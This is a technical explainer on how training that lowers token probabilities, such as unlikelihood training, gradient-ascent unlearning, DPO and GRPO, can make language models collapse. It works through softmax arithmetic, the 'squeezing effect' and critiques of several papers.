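# Why pushing down token probabilities can collapse a language model

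## How a model is trained to avoid a token

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are whole words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of 50,000 entries or more. Nearly all of a model's training raises the probability of tokens that people wrote. A smaller group of methods lowers the probability of text that developers want the model to avoid, such as looping phrases, the worse of two answers, a person's home address or a failed attempt at a maths problem. These methods work in moderation, but when pushed further, they can leave the model repeating itself, writing broken sentences or producing gibberish, sometimes on prompts unrelated to the unwanted text. Researchers use "collapse" to mean a lasting loss of usable output during training, whether the output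 turns repetitive or random.

### From scores to probabilities

For any piece of text so far, the network computes one raw score per vocabulary entry. This score is the token's logit, written z, and it can be any positive or negative number. A function known as the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to one. Because of the division, raising one logit lowers the probability of every other token, even though their logits stay the same.

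After the text "She poured the coffee into the", a model with a toy vocabulary of four tokens might have logits of 4 for *cup*, 2 for *mug*, 1 for *sink* and −1 for *piano*. The softmax then gives *cup* a probability of 83.9%, *mug* 11.4%, *sink* 4.2% and *piano* 0.6%.

Training uses the natural logarithm of these probabilities, the log-probability, which here is −0.18 for *cup* and −5.18 for *piano*. Log-probabilities are measured in nats, and a fall of one nat divides a probability by about 2.72. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. For a response of several hundred tokens this product is extremely small, so adding the logarithms is more convenient.

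### The ordinary update and its reversal

Ordinary training compares the model's prediction at each position in an existing text with the token that actually came next. In this method, called teacher forcing, the model is always given the true preceding text, even where it would have written something else. A mask hides the later tokens from each position, so one pass through the network can score every position.

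The loss at each position is −log p, where p is the model's predicted probability for the observed token. Its gradient with respect to the logits is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted at the observed token. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), uses this gradient as the basis for analysing most current training methods. A gradient descent step with learning rate η raises the observed token's logit by η(1 − p) and lowers every other logit by η times that token's probability.

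Suppose the text continued with *mug*. Applying one step directly to the four logits, with η set to an unrealistically large 1 to make the change visible, raises *mug* from 11.4% to 40.3% and cuts *cup* from 83.9% to 53.0%. *Sink* also rises, from 4.2% to 5.9%, because its logit falls much less than the logit of *cup*. In a real model, the step changes the network's parameters, which all the logits share, so the logits do not move independently. The push on *mug* shrinks to zero as its probability approaches one.

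A negative gradient reverses the sign of the usual update. The penalised token's logit falls by η(1 − p), and every other token's logit rises in proportion to its probability. Ren points out that many methods amount to the usual training step with a negative learning rate. Unlike ordinary descent, which minimises a well-defined loss and has established convergence guarantees, the reversed step often has undesirable effects. In the toy example, one reversed step on *mug* lowers its probability from 11.4% to 2.3%.

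He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, combine the two updates in an early algorithm for removing hostile replies from a dialogue model. The first update subtracts the gradient of the hostile sentence's log-probability from the parameters. The second adds the gradient for a normal sentence from the training data, multiplied by 0.1 or 1 depending on the dataset. In preliminary runs, they found that the model needed the second update to keep its original performance.

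### Where developers use it

One early use was to reduce repetition. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) found that when a conventionally trained model always picked its most likely next token, 43% of the n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. The paper's remedy, unlikelihood training, adds a penalty to ordinary training for tokens that have already appeared in the context or that complete a repeated phrase in the model's own output.

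Unlearning aims to make a model forget text it has memorised. Retraining from scratch without that text is extremely expensive, so in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) negated the training objective on the chosen sequences and ran a few updates. This is plain gradient ascent, and the hope is that raising the loss roughly undoes the gradient descent that stored the text.

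In preference training, each example pairs a preferred response with a rejected response to the same prompt. Methods such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. This training applies a negative gradient to every token in the rejected response, including the many tokens that were good.

In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the negative examples come from the model's own attempts. The model samples a group of attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and each attempt gets an advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the best-known method of this kind, training lowers the probability of the tokens in any attempt with a negative advantage.

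Ren treats these as variations on one gradient, that of a response's log-probability, each with a different multiplier. They also differ in where the penalised text comes from. Training is on-policy when the current model has just sampled the responses, and off-policy when they come from elsewhere, such as a dataset collected in advance. Ren classes GRPO as on-policy because it draws fresh samples each round, but *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026; a different Ren) describes it as off-policy because a slightly older copy of the model produces the samples and training then reuses them for several updates. The distinction matters for collapse because a model rarely samples tokens to which it gives very low probability, so on-policy penalties mostly fall on tokens with a fair amount of probability to lose. A rejected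 answer from a dataset can contain tokens to which the model already gives almost none.

### Measuring the damage

The most direct check for collapse is to let the model write and count repeats. Welleck and colleagues define a score, seq-rep-n, as one minus the fraction of n-grams in a continuation that are distinct. For example, a continuation of 100 tokens contains 97 runs of four tokens. If it repeats a six-token phrase throughout, only six of those runs are distinct, and the score is about 0.94. Human text scored 0.006 on this measure and their conventionally trained baseline scored 0.442, so a high score after negative training means little without the score from before training, measured with tokens picked the same way.

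Counting n-grams also misses some obvious failures. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi et al., 2026) trained 17 families of base models to rank responses. In the Gemma-2-9B run, the repetition-based check flagged no samples, yet 11 of the 12 saved samples cycled through forms of the word *crash*. The paper therefore added a count of word stems. It also used the original model to score the trained model's samples, because text that is very improbable under the original model is suspect even if it never repeats.

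Perplexity measures how well a model predicts human text, and lower is better. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a value of 26 means roughly that the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 26 tokens. He and Glass compared perplexity before and after negative training. On one dialogue dataset, the share of listed hostile sentences that some input could make likely fell from 16.4% to 0.04%, while perplexity rose only from 59.49 to 62.11. On film subtitles, perplexity in the worst configuration rose from 70.81 to 77.90. Some of the harm came from words that were frequent in the hostile sentences, such as "you" and "are", which sometimes received low probability in normal text too, so He and Glass stopped penalising the most common ones.

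Perplexity is a poor test for collapse because it relies on teacher forcing. The model gets the correct context at every position and never has to continue from its own mistakes. Welleck and colleagues reported two models with similar perplexity, 25.42 and 25.64, but four-gram repetition of 0.137 and 0.442. Jang and colleagues doubted perplexity's value for judging unlearning and left it out of their main evaluation. They used nine classification benchmarks and four dialogue tasks instead, and reported little or no loss for the larger models, though trying to forget many samples at once degraded performance substantially. Classification scores can also miss collapse, since a model can choose well among fixed answers and still write badly.

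Entropy describes the shape of the predicted distribution:

H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

Entropy is zero when one token holds all the probability and largest when every token is equally likely. The toy distribution above has an entropy of 0.56 nats, out of a maximum of 1.39 for four tokens. Entropy helps tell the two kinds of collapse apart. In the reinforcement-learning runs of YSS and colleagues, low-entropy collapse gave repetitive, malformed text, and high-entropy collapse gave varied continuations unrelated to the task. There is no single healthy value, so people watch for a sustained drift in either direction.

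The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a model has moved from its starting point. For a new distribution p and an original q it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

and it is zero only if the two are identical. The ordinary step towards *mug* moved the toy model by 0.29 nats, with no harm done, which is a reminder that KL divergence registers change and not damage. Still, a rapid climb is a warning. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, recorded one during gradient-ascent unlearning, in a run where the model's general usefulness fell to zero and its answers became gibberish.

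The last measure tracks the probability of the model's most likely token. During DPO training, Ren went through fixed texts position by position, took the model's top-ranked token at each, and tracked the probability of the resulting sequence. It kept rising while the probabilities of the preferred, rejected and unseen responses all fell. Li and colleagues add up the probability that tokens lost relative to the original model, then calculate what share of it went to the token that gained the most. In a run on Llama-2-7B that share was 89%, and almost every sample the model wrote degenerated into repeating that token. The same model picked the best of four responses correctly in 99.5% of 600 unseen lists, so the ranking task alone would not have revealed the collapse.

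### What the update leaves open

The probabilities at every position must sum to one, so whatever a penalised token loses, other tokens gain. An ordinary update specifies which token should gain probability, the one that people wrote, while a negative update specifies only which token should lose it. The reversed step on *mug* freed about nine percentage points. All nine could go to *cup*, and the sentence would read as well as before, but they could also go to *piano*. Both outcomes avoid *mug* equally well, and the developer has expressed no preference between them.

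The probability freed by penalising a token can go to different places, depending on the softmax, the distribution the model already had, and the parameters that tokens share. Ren finds that penalising an unlikely token tends to move probability to the token that was already most likely, which he calls the squeezing effect. But in Li and colleagues' Llama-2 run, 89% of the freed probability went to a token that the original model had ranked far down its vocabulary.

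## Where the removed probability goes

The reversed step on *mug* lowered that word's probability by 9.1 percentage points, but *cup* gained 11.4 points, rising from 83.9% to 95.3%. The other 2.3 points came from *sink*, which fell from 4.2% to 2.1%, and *piano*, which fell from 0.6% to 0.3%, although the step penalised neither. The sentence still reads well because *cup* was already a good word, but the distribution became more lopsided than removing *mug* required. This happens because of a property of the softmax that appears even in a single update at a single position.

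### One step on the logits

Write c for the penalised token. Its log-probability is its own logit minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator:

log p_c = z_c − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Raising z_c slightly increases both terms, and on balance log p_c grows at the rate 1 − p_c. Raising any other logit z_i increases only the denominator, so log p_c falls at the rate p_i. Gradient ascent moves every logit in the direction that lowers log p_c, in proportion to its rate. A step of size η therefore lowers z_c by η(1 − p_c) and raises every other z_i by η·p_i.

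The other tokens' logits rise by a total equal to the fall in the penalised token's logit, because the other tokens' probabilities sum to 1 − p_c. The likelier a token already is, the more its logit rises. Ren explains why with an example in which the penalised token has logit −10 and the leading token has logit 10. The penalised token's probability is a fraction with numerator e^−10, and the step can shrink that fraction by enlarging the denominator as well as by reducing the numerator. The exponential is steepest at the largest logit, so a small rise there enlarges the denominator more than the same rise in any other logit.

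The update above is the sum of two changes. The first, a sharpening move, raises every logit, including that of c, by η times its token's probability. It lifts likely tokens more than unlikely ones, and it is the same whichever token the step penalises. The second lowers the logit of c by η. Ordinary training does the reverse, lowering every logit by η·p_i, which flattens the distribution, and raising the observed token's logit by η.

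### From logits to probabilities

If every logit rose by the same amount, the softmax would return the same distribution. A token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average, where the average weights each token by its probability. For a step small enough that terms in η² do not matter,

Δp_i ≈ p_i (Δz_i − Σ_j p_j Δz_j)

The average rise works out as η(S − p_c), where S = Σ_j p_j² is the sum of squared probabilities. Substituting it gives the changes for the other tokens and for c:

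Δp_i ≈ η·p_i (p_i + p_c − S), for i ≠ c

Δp_c ≈ −η·p_c (1 + S − 2p_c)

YSS and colleagues derive the formula for the other tokens in their analysis of reinforcement learning, where the advantage multiplies the step. Setting the advantage to −1 gives the case discussed here. S is the chance that two independent draws from the distribution produce the same token. It is close to 1 when one token dominates, and it equals 1/V when V tokens are equally likely.

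The penalised token always loses probability, because its bracket, 1 + S − 2p_c, equals (1 − p_c)² plus the squares of the other probabilities, which is positive. Any other token gains probability if the sum of its probability and the penalised token's is greater than S, and loses probability if the sum is less than S.

The most likely unpenalised token, with probability p_m, always gains. No other unpenalised token is more likely, so S is at most p_c² + p_m(1 − p_c). Therefore p_m + p_c − S is at least p_c(1 − p_c + p_m), which is positive. If the penalised token's probability is at least S, no other token can lose probability. YSS and colleagues prove that the most likely token in any distribution has probability at least S, so a small step against the leading token raises the probability of every other token.

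### Four tokens

Suppose that after the text "The train was", a model gives *late* a probability of 0.70, *full* 0.20, *early* 0.08 and *purple* 0.02. Then S is 0.5368. The table gives the first-order changes, in units of η, for a step against *purple* and a step against *late*.

| Token | Probability | Sharpening move | Drop on *purple* | Total, penalising *purple* | Drop on *late* | Total, penalising *late* |
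|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *late* | 0.70 | +0.114 | +0.014 | +0.128 | −0.210 | −0.096 |
| *full* | 0.20 | −0.067 | +0.004 | −0.063 | +0.140 | +0.073 |
| *early* | 0.08 | −0.037 | +0.002 | −0.035 | +0.056 | +0.019 |
| *purple* | 0.02 | −0.010 | −0.020 | −0.030 | +0.014 | +0.004 |

Penalising *purple* raises the probability of *late* by 0.128η, but only 0.030η of that comes from *purple*. The rest, about three quarters of the gain, comes from *full* and *early*, two reasonable words that were not penalised. The distribution's entropy, which starts at 0.85 nats, falls by about 0.26η. Penalising *full* lowers the entropy by about 0.35η, more than penalising *purple* does, and *late* gains 0.254η, about a tenth of it from *early* and *purple*. Penalising *late* raises the entropy by about 0.15η, because the probability it loses goes to all the other words, mostly to *full*.

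The formula is accurate only for small steps. With η at 0.1, the exact changes for a step against *purple* are +0.0126, −0.0063, −0.0035 and −0.0028, which nearly match a tenth of the totals in the table. With η at 1, the formula gives *purple* an impossible probability of −1%. The exact softmax gives 0.4%, with *late* at 80.6%, *full* at 14.0% and *early* at 5.0%. At this step size, the formula still predicts the direction of each change correctly but gets the amounts wrong.

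More than one token can gain probability. With probabilities of 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, S is 0.375. A step against the 0.05 token adds 0.056η to the 0.45 token and 0.030η to the 0.40 token, which widens the gap between them, while the 0.10 token loses 0.023η.

### Banning a token at decoding

Text-generation software can forbid a token without any training by lowering its logit just before the softmax, usually to minus infinity. This causes the drop without the sharpening move. The other logits do not change, so the other probabilities keep their ratios and each grows by the factor 1/(1 − p_c). Forbidding *purple* gives *late* 71.4%, *full* 20.4% and *early* 8.2%. Forbidding *late* gives *full* 66.7%, *early* 26.7% and *purple* 6.7%. The most likely remaining token gains the most probability, but only because it already had the most, and no remaining token loses any.

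The two cases are easy to confuse because both raise the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. A ban raises their *probabilities* in this proportion, while gradient ascent raises their *logits*, and the exponential then turns a larger rise into a larger growth factor. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the same distinction, contrasting the "Rich-get-Richer" logit update with a linear redistribution. But its conclusion that negative feedback speeds an irreversible collapse into low entropy is too general, because penalising *late* raises the entropy, as does a small step against the leading token in any uneven distribution.

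*SPS* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for reasoning, explains the squeeze through the denominator. According to the paper, a negative update on an unlikely token mainly enlarges the denominator, which lowers nearly all probabilities, but dominant tokens lose proportionally less. The denominator does grow, but its growth divides every probability by the same factor, so it cannot favour any token. In the step against *purple* with η at 1, the denominator grows by a factor of 1.75. *Late* gains probability because its numerator grows by a larger factor, 2.01. *Full* and *early* lose probability because their numerators grow by factors of only 1.22 and 1.08.

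### Penalising a token that is almost gone

With gradient ascent, the amount of probability that moves does not depend on the amount removed, because the part of the update that sharpens the distribution does not involve the penalised token. Asking where the removed probability goes wrongly suggests that the two amounts are linked.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 71%, 20% and 9%, and a fourth has a probability of one in a million. A step of size η against the fourth token lowers its probability by about 0.0000016η. It also raises the leading token's probability by 0.112η, and lowers the 20% token's by 0.070η and the 9% token's by 0.042η. The leading token gains about 70,000 times as much probability as the penalised token loses.

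Unlikely targets are therefore the dangerous ones for this loss. If the model already gives a token almost no probability, the step barely lowers it but sharpens the rest of the distribution just as much. *Anchored Policy Optimization* and *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) both lower the token's probability instead of its logarithm. This multiplies every logit change by p_c, so the whole update shrinks as the token becomes less likely. The update's direction stays the same, and *Beyond the Sampled Token* proves that the top-ranked alternative still receives the largest logit increase.

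### What Ren and Sutherland prove

Ren and Sutherland (2025) named the "squeezing effect" in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. An appendix analyses it in a simplified model, a logistic regression with V classes. A deep network turns each input x into a feature vector φ(x), and a linear output layer turns the features into V logits for the softmax. Ren and Sutherland freeze the features and train only the output layer, with a negative learning rate on the penalised class.

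In this set-up the logits move as described above, except that the squared length of the feature vector multiplies the step, making the effective step s = |η|·‖φ(x)‖². The same learning rate therefore changes the logits more for an input with a longer feature vector.

Their lemma gives the ratio α_i of a token's probability after the step to its probability before. In terms of the positive step s, it reads

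α_i = Σ_j exp(z_j) / Σ_j β_j exp(z_j)

Each factor β_j is the growth of token j's numerator divided by the growth of token i's. When i is not the penalised token,

β_j = exp(s(p_j − p_i)) for j ≠ c, and β_c = exp(s(p_c − p_i − 1))

When i is the penalised token, β_c is 1 and every other β_j is exp(s(1 + p_j − p_c)). Dividing the top and bottom of the ratio by the old denominator simplifies it to

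α_i = 1 / Σ_j p_j β_j

So a token loses probability if the probability-weighted average of its β factors is above one, and gains probability if that average is below one. Unlike the formula with S, this is exact for a step of any size.

In the step against *purple* with s at 1, the β factors for *late* are 1 for itself, 0.61 for *full*, 0.54 for *early* and 0.19 for *purple*. Their weighted average is 0.868, so the probability of *late* grows by a factor of 1.152, from 70% to 80.6%. For *full*, the factor from *late* is 1.65 and has 70% of the weight. The average is 1.431, so *full* shrinks to 0.699 of its old probability.

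Two guarantees follow from the lemma, for every starting distribution and every step size:

- **The penalised token loses.** When i is c, every other β_j is above one, because 1 + p_j − p_c is always positive. The average is then above one.
- **The most likely other token gains.** When i is that token, no p_j among the unpenalised tokens is larger than p_i, so none of their β factors is above one. The factor for c is strictly below one, because p_c − p_i − 1 is negative. The average is then below one.

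If the penalised token was itself the most likely, the second guarantee applies to the runner-up.

For the second guarantee, the body of the paper says that the lost probability is "largely" squeezed into the most confident output, but the appendix proves only that this output gains probability. The appendix also proves that when all V tokens start out equally likely, each unpenalised token's probability grows by the same factor, V/(V − 1 + e^−s), so the lost probability spreads evenly among them and "largely" is false. With 50 tokens at 2% each and s = 1, the penalised token falls to 0.75% and the other 49 rise to 2.03% each.

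### The tendencies

Ren and Sutherland present the rest as trends, and the small-step formula can check each of them.

**Uneven distributions.** In a slightly uneven distribution, they expect less likely tokens to lose probability and more likely ones to gain it, though they warn that this may not always hold. In their argument, other tokens at least as likely as token i pull its probability down, while less likely tokens and the penalised token push it up. An unlikely token has more tokens pulling it down.

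Under the small-step formula, an unpenalised token loses probability only if it and the penalised token together have less probability than S, so at least one of them must be below S/2. A slightly uneven distribution doesn't meet this condition. With probabilities of 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22, S is 0.252, and any two tokens add up to far more than that. A step against the 0.22 token therefore raises the others by 0.069η, 0.059η and 0.050η, with likelier tokens gaining more.

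**Peaked distributions.** When one token holds most of the probability, Ren and Sutherland argue that its β factor dominates the average for every other token, and all the others fall. This is an approximation, because they drop the remaining terms. Under the small-step formula, every token except the leading one loses probability if the leading token holds more than about 58% and the step penalises some other token. At 58%, the penalised token and any third token together hold at most 0.42, while S is at least 0.58² + 2 × 0.21², or about 0.425. *Late*, at 70%, is past this threshold. Ren and Sutherland expect peaked distributions to be normal in language models, because only a small part of a large vocabulary makes sense as the next word.

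**The penalised token's own probability.** They also find that penalising a less likely token makes the other non-leading tokens lose probability more easily. For small steps, this holds exactly when comparing penalised tokens within one distribution, because the relative change in a token i's probability is η(p_i + p_c − S). *Early* loses about 44η per cent of its probability when the penalised token is *purple*, and 26η per cent when it is *full*.

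The paper's body also claims that the leading token gains more when the target is less likely, but the calculation gives the opposite result. *Late* gains 0.254η from a step against *full* and only 0.128η from a step against the less likely *purple*. The sharpening move is the same in both cases, while the drop frees more probability when the target is more likely. When the target is unlikely, the leading token gains less, but a larger share of that gain comes from unpenalised tokens.

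**Step size.** A higher learning rate or a longer feature vector amplifies all of these effects, according to Ren and Sutherland, possibly by more than one would expect, because s is inside an exponential. It can also change which tokens lose probability. In the near-even distribution above, a small step against the 22% token raises the other three. At a very large effective step of 20, the leading token rises from 28% to 50% and the 24% token falls to 19%. The exponential magnifies small differences in probability, so a big enough step leaves almost all the probability with the leading token.

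### The toy experiment

Ren and Sutherland illustrate the analysis with a model of 50 classes and 5 features. They draw the features at random and apply one update with a learning rate of 0.5 in absolute value.

In the first test the update is an ordinary one, towards class 21. Its probability rises and all the others fall. The remaining tests reverse the sign:

- Starting from a nearly flat distribution, with about 2% on each class, they penalise class 42. It falls sharply, and the lost probability spreads evenly over the rest.
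- Starting from a distribution with most of its probability on classes 5 to 11, they penalise class 11, the most likely. Classes 6, 9 and 10 take up the lost probability, and the unlikely classes barely change.
- Starting from the same distribution, they penalise class 42, which has a probability of roughly 0.00001. Class 11 rises sharply and every other class falls heavily, including classes 6, 9 and 10, which were fairly likely before the step.

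Ren and Sutherland liken the test on class 11 to on-policy training and the test on class 42 to off-policy training. The comparison is useful because the two tests use the same starting model and learning rate and differ only in the target.

They then repeat the unlikely-target test with 1,000 classes and find a stronger squeeze. From this they infer that the effect would matter in language models even at small learning rates, since a vocabulary often has more than 50,000 entries. This inference is weaker than the rest because the test does not isolate the number of classes. They say the effective step may have been larger in the 1,000-class run, because it depends on the length of the feature vector. The small-step formula also depends only on p_i, p_c and S, not on the number of classes. A large vocabulary matters to the extent that it contains many very unlikely tokens for training to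 penalise.

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, report a similar redistribution in their own multiclass logistic regression, again after negative updates to classes that already had low probability. The two experiments show that the effect can occur without a deep network, text or preference data. They aren't independent evidence about language models, because both use the kind of model that the lemma describes.

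### What one position leaves out

The proof covers one prediction at one position, with fixed features and only the output layer learning. Ren and Sutherland also assume plain gradient steps, whereas most language-model training uses optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each parameter. In a full model the earlier layers learn too, so the features change and the change in each logit depends on the changes in all the others. The guarantees then no longer apply as stated, though they saw the same pattern when they trained language models with DPO.

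The analysis also omits positive updates. Ren's thesis considers a pair of updates at the same position, one penalising a token and the other rewarding a different token. With equal step sizes the squeeze cancels, because the sharpening part of the penalty and the flattening part of the reward are equal and opposite. The net effect is to raise the rewarded token's logit by η and lower the penalised token's by η.

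Preference training uses such pairs, but the cancellation happens only where both updates share the same preceding text. In Ren's example, the preferred response begins "I think" and the rejected one begins "I don't believe". The first two words of each response follow identical text, so the squeeze cancels there. From the third word on, the preceding texts differ, and each penalty acts at a position without a matching reward.

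Ren tested whether the leftover effects accumulate, using a model with a vocabulary of 16 tokens in which each prediction depends only on the previous token. He drew positive and negative sequences of equal length uniformly at random and trained on both with steps of equal size and opposite sign. The model's distributions became noticeably more peaked, although the most likely token could change during training. Training on the positive sequences alone made the distributions flatter. The sequences contained no pattern to learn, so the peaks came from the updates themselves.

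The single-position analysis does not explain Li and colleagues' Llama-2 run, where most of the freed probability went to a token that had been very unlikely. In one step of the kind Ren and Sutherland analyse, an unlikely token can never gain more probability than the leading one, because it starts lower and its logit rises by less. Moving most of the freed probability to an unlikely token requires many steps, or parameters through which an update at one position affects others.

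## How hard each loss pushes: log p against log(1−p)

Gradient ascent keeps pushing on tokens that are almost gone because the gradient of its loss, log p, does not fade as p falls. In their work on repetition, Welleck and colleagues used another loss, which they called the unlikelihood loss:

−log(1 − p)

Training on either loss lowers p, the penalised token's probability, but the unlikelihood loss, −log(1−p), reaches zero when p does. The log p loss pushes hardest on tokens that are already unlikely, while the unlikelihood loss pushes hardest on likely ones, so they put different parts of the model's language at risk.

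### One direction, two strengths

Both losses depend on the model only through p. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, and the gradient of −log(1−p) is the gradient of p divided by 1−p. It follows that

∇[−log(1 − p)] = p/(1 − p) · ∇ log p

The weight p/(1−p) is the penalised token's odds, which are 1/9 at a probability of 10%, 1 at 50% and 9 at 90%. The identity holds for the logits and for every model parameter. The two losses therefore move the model in the same direction when they penalise a single token, so unlikelihood training also causes squeezing.

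The two losses push by very different amounts, though. In the example "The train was", gradient ascent against *purple* (2%) raised the probability of *late* (70%) by 0.128η. Unlikelihood multiplies that gain by its weight for *purple*, 0.0204, which reduces it to 0.0026η. When the target's probability is one in a million, the leading token gains 0.112η under gradient ascent and about a ten-millionth of η under unlikelihood.

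Unlikelihood still moves probability from unlikely tokens to the likeliest one when the target is more likely. A step against *full*, at 20%, has a weight of 0.25 and raises the probability of *late* by 0.064η, partly at the expense of *early* and *purple*. Above 50%, the weight exceeds one and unlikelihood pushes harder than log p. A step against *late* itself, at 70%, has a weight of 2.33 and lowers its probability by 0.22η, compared with 0.096η under log p.

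The two losses push in the same direction on a single token but not on a whole response, because they weight its tokens differently. Gradient ascent pushes hardest on tokens the model gave low probability, while unlikelihood pushes hardest on those it gave high probability.

### The push at five probabilities

Multiplying the gradient-ascent push, η(1−p), by the weight gives the unlikelihood push, ηp. A third option is to minimise p itself, which has a weight of p and a push of ηp(1−p). *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples* (Tuan and Wang, 2024) compares the unlikelihood loss with ExMATE, which minimises p when the penalised response is a single token. The table leaves out the factor η.

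| Probability p | Unlikelihood weight, p/(1−p) | Push under gradient ascent, 1−p | Push under unlikelihood, p | Push under a penalty on p, p(1−p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Gradient ascent pushes hardest on tokens whose probability is already near zero, while unlikelihood pushes hardest on tokens whose probability is near one. A penalty on p pushes mainly on tokens with intermediate probabilities and very little on those near either extreme.

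This changes which training data are risky. If the model samples the penalised token itself, the average push at a position is 1−S under gradient ascent and S under unlikelihood, where S is the sum of squared probabilities. At most positions in fluent text, the model is nearly certain of the next token. Where the leading token has 99% probability, S is about 0.98, so the average push is 0.02 under gradient ascent and 0.98 under unlikelihood. On-policy data therefore get a weak push under gradient ascent but a nearly full-strength one under unlikelihood.

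ExMATE (exponential maximising average treatment effect) behaves differently on a response of several tokens. Its penalty is the geometric mean g of the token probabilities, so all T tokens in a response share one weight, g/T. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001, the geometric mean is 0.164, and the loss pushes the rare token with a strength of 0.041 and each of the others with 0.004. Within one response, then, ExMATE pushes rare tokens harder than likely ones, just as gradient ascent does, and the shared weight fades only once the response as a whole is unlikely. Negative preference optimization also has a weight that fades for the whole response, but it fades as the response becomes unlikely relative to its probability under the original model.

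### What "bounded" means

Log p and the unlikelihood loss, −log(1−p), are each bounded at only one end, though researchers often call log p unbounded and the unlikelihood loss bounded. As p approaches zero, log p falls without limit, from −0.7 at 50% to −13.8 at one in a million and −27.6 at one in a trillion, so training can always lower it further, whereas the unlikelihood loss falls only to zero. As p approaches one, log p levels off at zero, but the unlikelihood loss rises without limit, reaching 4.6 at 99% and 13.8 at 99.9999%.

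Training lowers the loss, so a loss with no lower bound is worse than one with no upper bound. Minimising log p pushes p toward 0, where the loss falls without limit. Minimising −log(1−p) also pushes p toward 0, but this loss can't fall below 0, and it grows without limit only near p = 1, which training moves away from.

The derivative of log p with respect to p is 1/p, which goes to infinity as p approaches zero, and the derivative of −log(1−p) is 1/(1−p), which does the same as p approaches one. But the derivative of p with respect to its own logit is p(1−p). Multiplying by this factor gives a gradient on the logit of 1−p for log p and p for −log(1−p), and neither can exceed one.

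### Adding the token that people wrote

Welleck and colleagues do not use the penalty alone. At each position they add it, multiplied by a coefficient α, to the ordinary loss on the true next token. Write k for the true token and p for the probability of a single penalised token. They derive these changes to the logits, in units of η:

- true token: 1 − p_k + α·p_k·p/(1−p)
- penalised token: −(1 + α)·p
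- any other token j: −p_j·(1 − α·p/(1−p))

The logits of the other tokens fall when p is below 1/(1+α) and rise when it is above. At the threshold, the true token's logit rises by one, the penalised token's falls by one, and the others stay the same. The flattening from the ordinary loss then exactly offsets the sharpening from the penalty, as in Ren's pair of updates with equal step sizes.

Suppose the true word after "The train was" is *full*, the penalised word is *late*, and α is 1. Ordinary training would raise the logit of *full* by 0.8 and lower that of *late* by 0.7. With the penalty, *full* rises by 1.27 and *late* falls by 1.4, while *early* and *purple* rise by 0.11 and 0.03 instead of falling. If the penalised word is *purple*, the penalty has little effect, and *full* rises by 0.804 instead of 0.8.

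In *Straight to the Gradient*, Lin, Han and Joty (2021) object to the unlikelihood loss's behavior above the threshold, where the push on the true token is one plus a positive multiple of p_k and so grows as that token becomes more likely. They reason that training shrinks the size of the gradient, and since this gradient can shrink only if p_k falls, the loss may teach the model to avoid the true token.

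Their algebra is right, but their conclusion does not follow. Gradient descent reduces the loss by following its slope, and does not aim for a small slope. The update to the true token's logit is positive at every value of p, and the token's probability, p_k, rises too. When α is 1, a penalised token above the threshold has more than half the probability, so it is the most likely token, and a small step against the most likely token raises every other token. The small-step formula gives a rise in p_k at every value of p for each coefficient Lin and colleagues tried (0.5, 1 and 1.5). The penalty could reduce p_k only if α were far larger and the squeeze outweighed the reward.

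The ScaleGrad method needs no separate penalty. It multiplies the probabilities of words that have not yet appeared in the text by a constant such as 0.2, rescales the distribution to sum to one, and applies the ordinary loss to the result. Because this lowers the probabilities of new words and raises those of used words, training pushes a correct new word up harder and a wrong used word down harder.

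On Wikipedia text, perplexity averaged over three runs was 13.2 with the ordinary loss, 16.1 with unlikelihood at α = 1 and 14.2 with ScaleGrad. Welleck and colleagues saw perplexity rise by only 5% with unlikelihood on the same corpus, counting whole words instead of word fragments. The unlikelihood loss therefore reduces predictive accuracy somewhat, but we can't confirm the gradient argument from these figures, because penalising reasonable words that appeared earlier would also raise perplexity.

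### Do unlikelihood gradients explode?

Tuan and Wang wrote in 2024 that the unlikelihood gradient on the true token "explodes" when the penalised token is likely. Two papers from 2026 repeat the claim and present methods based on it.

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* that penalising a token with probability p raises the logit of any other token j by p_j·p/(1−p). If p is 99%, the factor p/(1−p) is 99, and they conclude that the update to all the other logits is about 100 times its normal size and goes to infinity as p approaches one.

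The pushes on all the other tokens add up to exactly p, so the push on any one of them is at most p. The factor p/(1−p) goes to infinity as p approaches 1, but it multiplies each other token's probability p_j, and those probabilities add up to only 1−p. At p = 0.99, the factor is 99 and the other probabilities add up to 0.01, so the pushes total 0.99.

Even a large step on the −log(1−p) loss has a mild effect. Suppose the penalised token has a probability of 99%, two others have 0.8% and 0.2%, and the step size η is 1. The penalised logit falls by 0.99 and the others rise by 0.79 and 0.20, which changes the probabilities to 94.8%, 4.6% and 0.6%. Gradient ascent with the same step size would have left the penalised token at 98.98%.

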